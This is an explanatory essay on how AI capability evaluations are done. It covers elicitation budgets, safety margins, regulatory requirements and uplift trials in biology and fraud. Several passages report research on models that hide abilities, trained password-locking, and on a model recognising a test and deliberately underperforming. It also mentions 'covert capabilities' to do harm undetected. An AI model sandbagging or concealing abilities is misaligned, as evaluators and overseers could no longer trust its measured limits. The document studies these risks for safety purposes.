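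On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, a typical published evaluation stops the model after 64,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, about 78 times as many. When the model's working grew too long to handle, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers to a problem. In half the runs they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half they got only a neutral acknowledgement.

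The larger budgets raised scores substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, the maths benchmark FrontierMath and TerminalBench, which tests command-line tasks. Earlier hacking tests by the institute showed the same pattern. Other benchmarks gained less, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Submitting more than one answer improved scores on every benchmark. Splitting the budget among several fresh attempts worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks where the model builds on its earlier work, such as repairing a program.

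Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss a growing part of what they can do. Suppose an old model scores 20% with a small budget and 25% with a large one, while its successor scores 25% and 50%. A test using only the small budget would show a gain of 5 points, even though the score with the large budget rose by 25.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish the whole curve of score against computation. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the model has not reached its limit. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but not proof, because a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten it. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple and used the same ones on every benchmark, so someone who spent a month building agent software for a single task would probably get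 a higher score on it.

### Hiding an ability and looking for it

It is hard to know how much of a model's ability a test has missed, since nobody knows the model's full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew each model's score with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovered.

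On tasks that called for long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one type of problem also recovered performance on others, even ones the researchers had locked with a different password.

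When the example solutions came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model became better than that weaker model but stayed below its own hidden level, no matter how many solutions it was trained on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it any, could still recover most of the ability, as long as the model's initial attempts were reasonably good.

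This is encouraging for anyone testing a model whose abilities people can match, but less so for a model that can do something no person can, because nobody could write the example solution. Reinforcement learning might still work if people could recognise a good answer, but only if the model happened to produce one. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers had locked them by fairly simple training. An ability hidden in another way might be harder to recover. Fine-tuning on examples also doesn't show what the same model could do with tools and agent software, so evaluators need to try both.

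A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in its review of Claude Opus 4.6 that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken an assessment's results.

### How far below the threshold is far enough?

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its developer has finished testing it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the level of capability known to be hazardous.

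Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 50% of the problems in a hacking test. On this test, each tenfold increase in training computation adds 20 points. If later elicitation could bring a compute-equivalent gain of G, the highest score that leaves enough room is

50 − 20 × log₁₀(G).

| Later gain to allow for (G) | Safety margin | Highest acceptable score |
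|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 points | 36% |
| 20 | 26 points | 24% |
| 100 | 40 points | 10% |

A model that scores 30% passes if the developer allows for a gain of 5 and fails if it allows for 20. Both numbers are within AISI's quoted range, so the estimates are too imprecise to settle a case like this. Always choosing the widest margin would be safer, but it would also restrict many models that never become dangerous.

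The size of the margin also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can test it again in six months and add restrictions if necessary, so the margin has to cover only the improvements in elicitation made during those six months. A company that lets people download the model can't recall it, so the margin has to cover any improvement anyone ever finds.

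Steady gains of 20 points are also an assumption, and a dangerous one for long tasks. If an attack has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, a success rate of 80% per step gives

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

for the whole attack. Raising the rate per step to 95% gives 60%. Somewhat better agent software could therefore take the model from far below the threshold to above it. Scoring the steps separately gives earlier warning. AISI does this in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 milestones, where a model that never finishes can still show how close it came.

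### What the rules ask for

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should use state-of-the-art elicitation in their safety tests and at least match the effort that relevant attackers could make. They must also include a safety margin for abilities the tests missed and for later improvements. Signing the code is voluntary, though it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, which is understandable because the estimates are so uncertain, but this leaves developers free to choose a small one.

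OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, at the most capable settings and with the best agent software available. Using versions that rarely refuse makes sense because a refusal shows only that the model won't help with that prompt, and attackers are good at finding other prompts.

Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for the danger that AI will automate AI research. It changed this threshold, and another for new biological and chemical weapons, in the months before its August 2026 *Risk Report*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning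 is supposed to come before the danger. But the warning is useful only if the developer recognises it in time, and METR, an outside reviewer with extensive access to private data, thought Anthropic might have missed it.

### When safety depends on what a model can't do

METR also examined the section of Anthropic's report on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

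The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, the case for their safety depends on measuring their capabilities properly. An elicitation gap could remove the main reason for believing that a model is safe. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. The limitations it lists for this argument include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

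METR (2026) tested one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, before its release in June. METR gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on what it could do. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not establish an upper bound. To do that by testing alone, METR would have needed more tasks that were too hard for the model.

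METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Its results were also roughly in line with the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic shared some evidence that supported the same conclusion. The judgement was reasonable, but it is a different kind of evidence from a failed test. Better agent software might catch some of those mistakes, for example by having a second copy of the model check the instructions.

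It is getting harder to argue that a model is safe because of what it can't do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A developer that relies on this argument will eventually need a different one, and better elicitation mostly helps the developer learn when that point has come.

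### Is this what ordinary users would get?

One could object that evaluations with this much effort exaggerate the danger. Few people would give a model 5 million tokens for one question, and a criminal with 999 versions of an unfinished plan has nobody to tell him which is correct. In the British experiment with medical chatbots, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone.

Evidence from biology supports the objection more directly. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% would have succeeded with the model.) But a laboratory trial with 153 people found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025 and was small enough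 to miss a modest benefit. Even so, writing a plan is clearly different from completing an experiment, and a test that scored only the plans would have made the models look more dangerous than they were when those people used them.

A score from the strongest elicitation is a poor guide to what a typical user will do, but a much better guide to what a government or a well-funded criminal group could do. AISI varies its elicitation to match the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. McFadyen and colleagues' curves serve the same purpose, showing what somebody with little money could get from a model at the low end and what a rich organisation could get at the high end.

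The gap between what an expert and an ordinary user can get from a model can shrink quickly through shared software, which spreads faster than laboratory skill. An expert may need months to write agent software that turns a mediocre hacking model into a good one, but if the expert publishes it, anyone with access to the model can download it the same day.

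## How evaluations can account for who will use a capability, and how soon

Two models could both solve 60% of the problems in a hacking test and still pose very different risks. One might need a month of an expert's work to reach that score, while the other reaches it for anyone who types a request. The score also doesn't measure what else users need, such as a laboratory or an insurer's consent, or which bottleneck is stopping them today.

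### Four entries

An evaluation could report four things about a capability:

- the best performance that testers can elicit
- how well typical users do with it
- how much people use it now
- each remaining bottleneck, with the chance that it clears within a stated time

This scheme combines existing methods. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, draft guidance that the American standards agency published in January 2025, tells developers to get the best performance they can from a model in tests and to account for existing barriers when they estimate risk. The entry for typical users comes from *uplift studies*, experiments that measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The entry for current use comes from usage data like the data OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and the chances come from forecasting. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*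 already separates capability from use by asking readers to guess each one before it shows them a scenario for the economy of 2030.

Suppose a country screens 1,000,000 women a year for breast cancer, and a company sells software that can clear mammograms without a radiologist.

| Entry | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Best elicited performance | Finds 90% of cancers when engineers tune it to the site |
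| Typical performance | Finds 80% in ordinary hospitals |
| Current use | 1% of scans |
| Remaining bottleneck | Insurers exclude it. There is a 20% chance that they start covering it within a year, which would raise use to 40% |

If use otherwise stays at 1%, then

expected use = 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 1% = 8.8%.

That is almost nine times today's use, but use will not be 8.8% in either case. Suppose the software causes one extra missed cancer in every 5,000 scans. A year at 1% use would bring 2 extra misses and a year at 40% would bring 80, for an average of 17.6. A programme prepared to investigate 20 misses a year could handle the average, but would run a one-in-five risk of facing four times its capacity. The average is useful for comparing this risk with others, but preparations should be based on the 40% case, which is forty times today's use.

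When there are several bottlenecks, expected use depends on whether they are likely to clear together. Suppose national guidelines also forbid the software and also have a 20% chance of changing. If the two decisions are independent, there is only a 4% chance that both will favor the software, and expected use is about 2.6%. If a single good trial would persuade both the insurers and the guideline writers, expected use is back near 8.8%.

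### A laboratory trial with beginners

For misuse, the entry on typical users has to distinguish between kinds of user, such as beginners and trained scientists, who may gain very different amounts from the same model. Some of the best evidence on beginners comes from biology, including the 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect of AI.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of that generation would help people with almost no laboratory experience. The nonprofit Active Site recruited the participants, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading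 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

The trial's main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial cannot multiply by itself. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

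| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

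Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They designed this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The result is evidence against a fivefold effect, but it is consistent with both no effect and a doubling.

The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, which may be why they didn't help with assembly. Participants also didn't always make full use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

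Models of the same generation made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing the programming ones. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, as in trials with doctors and patients.

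Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge that beginners lacked, but they still struggled to carry out the work.

Neither study shows what AI does for experts. One of the researchers on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that work on studies of experts should begin now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. Experts may well gain more, since they already have the skills the beginners lacked. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project needed specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, which a beginner could not have provided.

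### From a capability to a harm

Threat-pathway analysis identifies the steps a particular person would need to take to cause a particular harm, and which of those steps AI makes easier. NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile lists who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how much the model would help with each, and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates the *marginal risk*, which is how much the model adds to the risk the same person already poses with existing tools.

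CSIS pictures this as a ladder up to a gate. The rungs are money, skills, equipment and contacts. A person may already have some of them, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. CSIS also wants evaluators to ask whether the same ability would help defenders. The four entries don't cover this, so a report on hacking would need a fifth that does.

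Suppose a gang wants to trick a company into sending it money. It has to find out who approves payments, forge a convincing email from the director and imitate the director's voice on the phone. Finally, the payment has to get past the bank's checks. The gang has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the first three steps without AI, and a 90% chance with it.

| Chance that the fraud succeeds | Bank stops 90% of such payments | Bank stops 50% |
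|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| With AI | 7.3% | 36% |

AI makes the fraud nearly six times as likely to succeed even with the bank's checks in place. If the bank relaxes them, the gang's chance of success rises by 5 percentage points without AI and by 29 with it. The checks therefore matter more as models improve, and relaxing them because fraud is currently rare would be an expensive mistake.

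CSIS recommends protecting whichever barriers AI is weakening. In biology, one such barrier is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The US government published a screening framework in 2023 and was due to update it in August 2025, but had not finished the update when CSIS wrote about it in 2026.

### Watching use as it grows

Developers' usage data can show a bottleneck moving. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees were building tools to keep track of the agents.

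Employees could also remove the bottleneck of human review by no longer reading the output. Use would then rise without any improvement in the model, and mistakes would be more likely to get through. An evaluator who lists human review as a barrier should check whether people still do it.

Frequently collected data can reveal a jump in use early. Anthropic (2026) now samples enough conversations to track Claude use hour by hour, and in April it began surveying users about AI's effects on their work. But outsiders can rarely check such figures or investigate their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most data on real use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies but collected the data for them.

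Usage data are even less informative about misuse. Criminals have reason to disguise what they are doing, and developers can't see what people do with downloaded models. Recorded misuse may be low just because the misuse is happening elsewhere.

A developer can also collect evidence by releasing a model to a small group first, then to more people if nothing goes wrong. NIST suggests choosing early deployments that show how people use the model without creating much risk. Vara monitors its mammogram software in a similar way at each hospital, and brings the radiologists back if the warning signals go outside set limits.

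A small early release can fail to reveal rare faults. Suppose the early users have 100,000 conversations and the developer finds no harmful incidents. If the true rate were 3 in 100,000, a clean record would occur only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But a rate of 3 in 100,000 would still mean 3,000 incidents in 100 million conversations. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble the early ones and that the developer would recognise an incident, and neither assumption is safe if the early users are vetted companies and the later ones include criminals.

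Methods for this kind of monitoring are still immature. NIST (2026) reviewed the literature and held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident tracking.

### Guessing when a bottleneck will clear

The chance in the fourth entry is the hardest number to estimate, and past forecasts of how technology would change work have a discouraging record. One prominent attempt, cited in Anthropic's labour market study, identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. The US government's forecasts for occupations have usually got the direction right, but have been little better than extending past trends.

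Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks, about five times the actual share. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with a median of 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, forecast 40%.

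After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to find 7% succeeding with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their forecasts could be too low this time, rather than too high, because they were extrapolating from a single trial and models have improved a great deal since.

In the mammogram example, a poor forecast does much more damage to the average than to the case to prepare for. If p is the chance that insurers start covering the software,

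expected use = 1% + 39% × p.

A forecaster who puts the chance of the change at 5% gets an expected use of about 3%, and one who puts it at 50% gets about 21%. Both would still prepare for 40% use, unless they thought the change too unlikely to plan for. The 40% is also an estimate, but it depends on what the next bottleneck allows, which hospitals can partly check by counting their staff and equipment.

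Developers could make these forecasts more useful by tracking how accurate they turn out to be. NIST suggests comparing past risk assessments with what similar models went on to do. If a company gave each of several bottlenecks a 20% chance of clearing and half of them cleared, readers would know to adjust the estimates in its next report.

### Which barriers to count

An uplift study can be out of date before it is published. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The developer would need to be able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed the model was more dangerous than expected.

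A trial can also underestimate what people will manage later, as they get better at using AI and other companies build tools around it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so their result doesn't show that a beginner could carry out a whole project.

Safeguards may be weaker barriers than they appear. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards, so a report that counted those safeguards as a strong barrier would have been wrong from the start.

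Other barriers are real but might disappear quickly. Developers could reasonably count a barrier only if they could respond before its loss did much harm. A skill that takes criminals six months to learn gives useful protection if the developer can restrict its model in a week, but that protection might be gone in a day if somebody publishes a free tool that makes the skill unnecessary. Good safeguards can take months to develop, so developers can respond faster by building them in advance, as the METR post recommends.

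One could reply that evaluators who ignore barriers exaggerate the risk and delay the benefits. The laboratory trial supports this, since the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning the results. Restrictions based on the higher estimate would have done some harm, because filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones from biologists.

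Evaluators should count barriers to using a capability, but how much weight they give them should depend on how the developer plans to release the model. The difficulty of laboratory work might be a good enough reason to offer a model through the company's own servers, with monitoring in place and stronger safeguards ready. It is a much weaker reason to let people download the same model, because the barrier would then have to last as long as anyone kept a copy.
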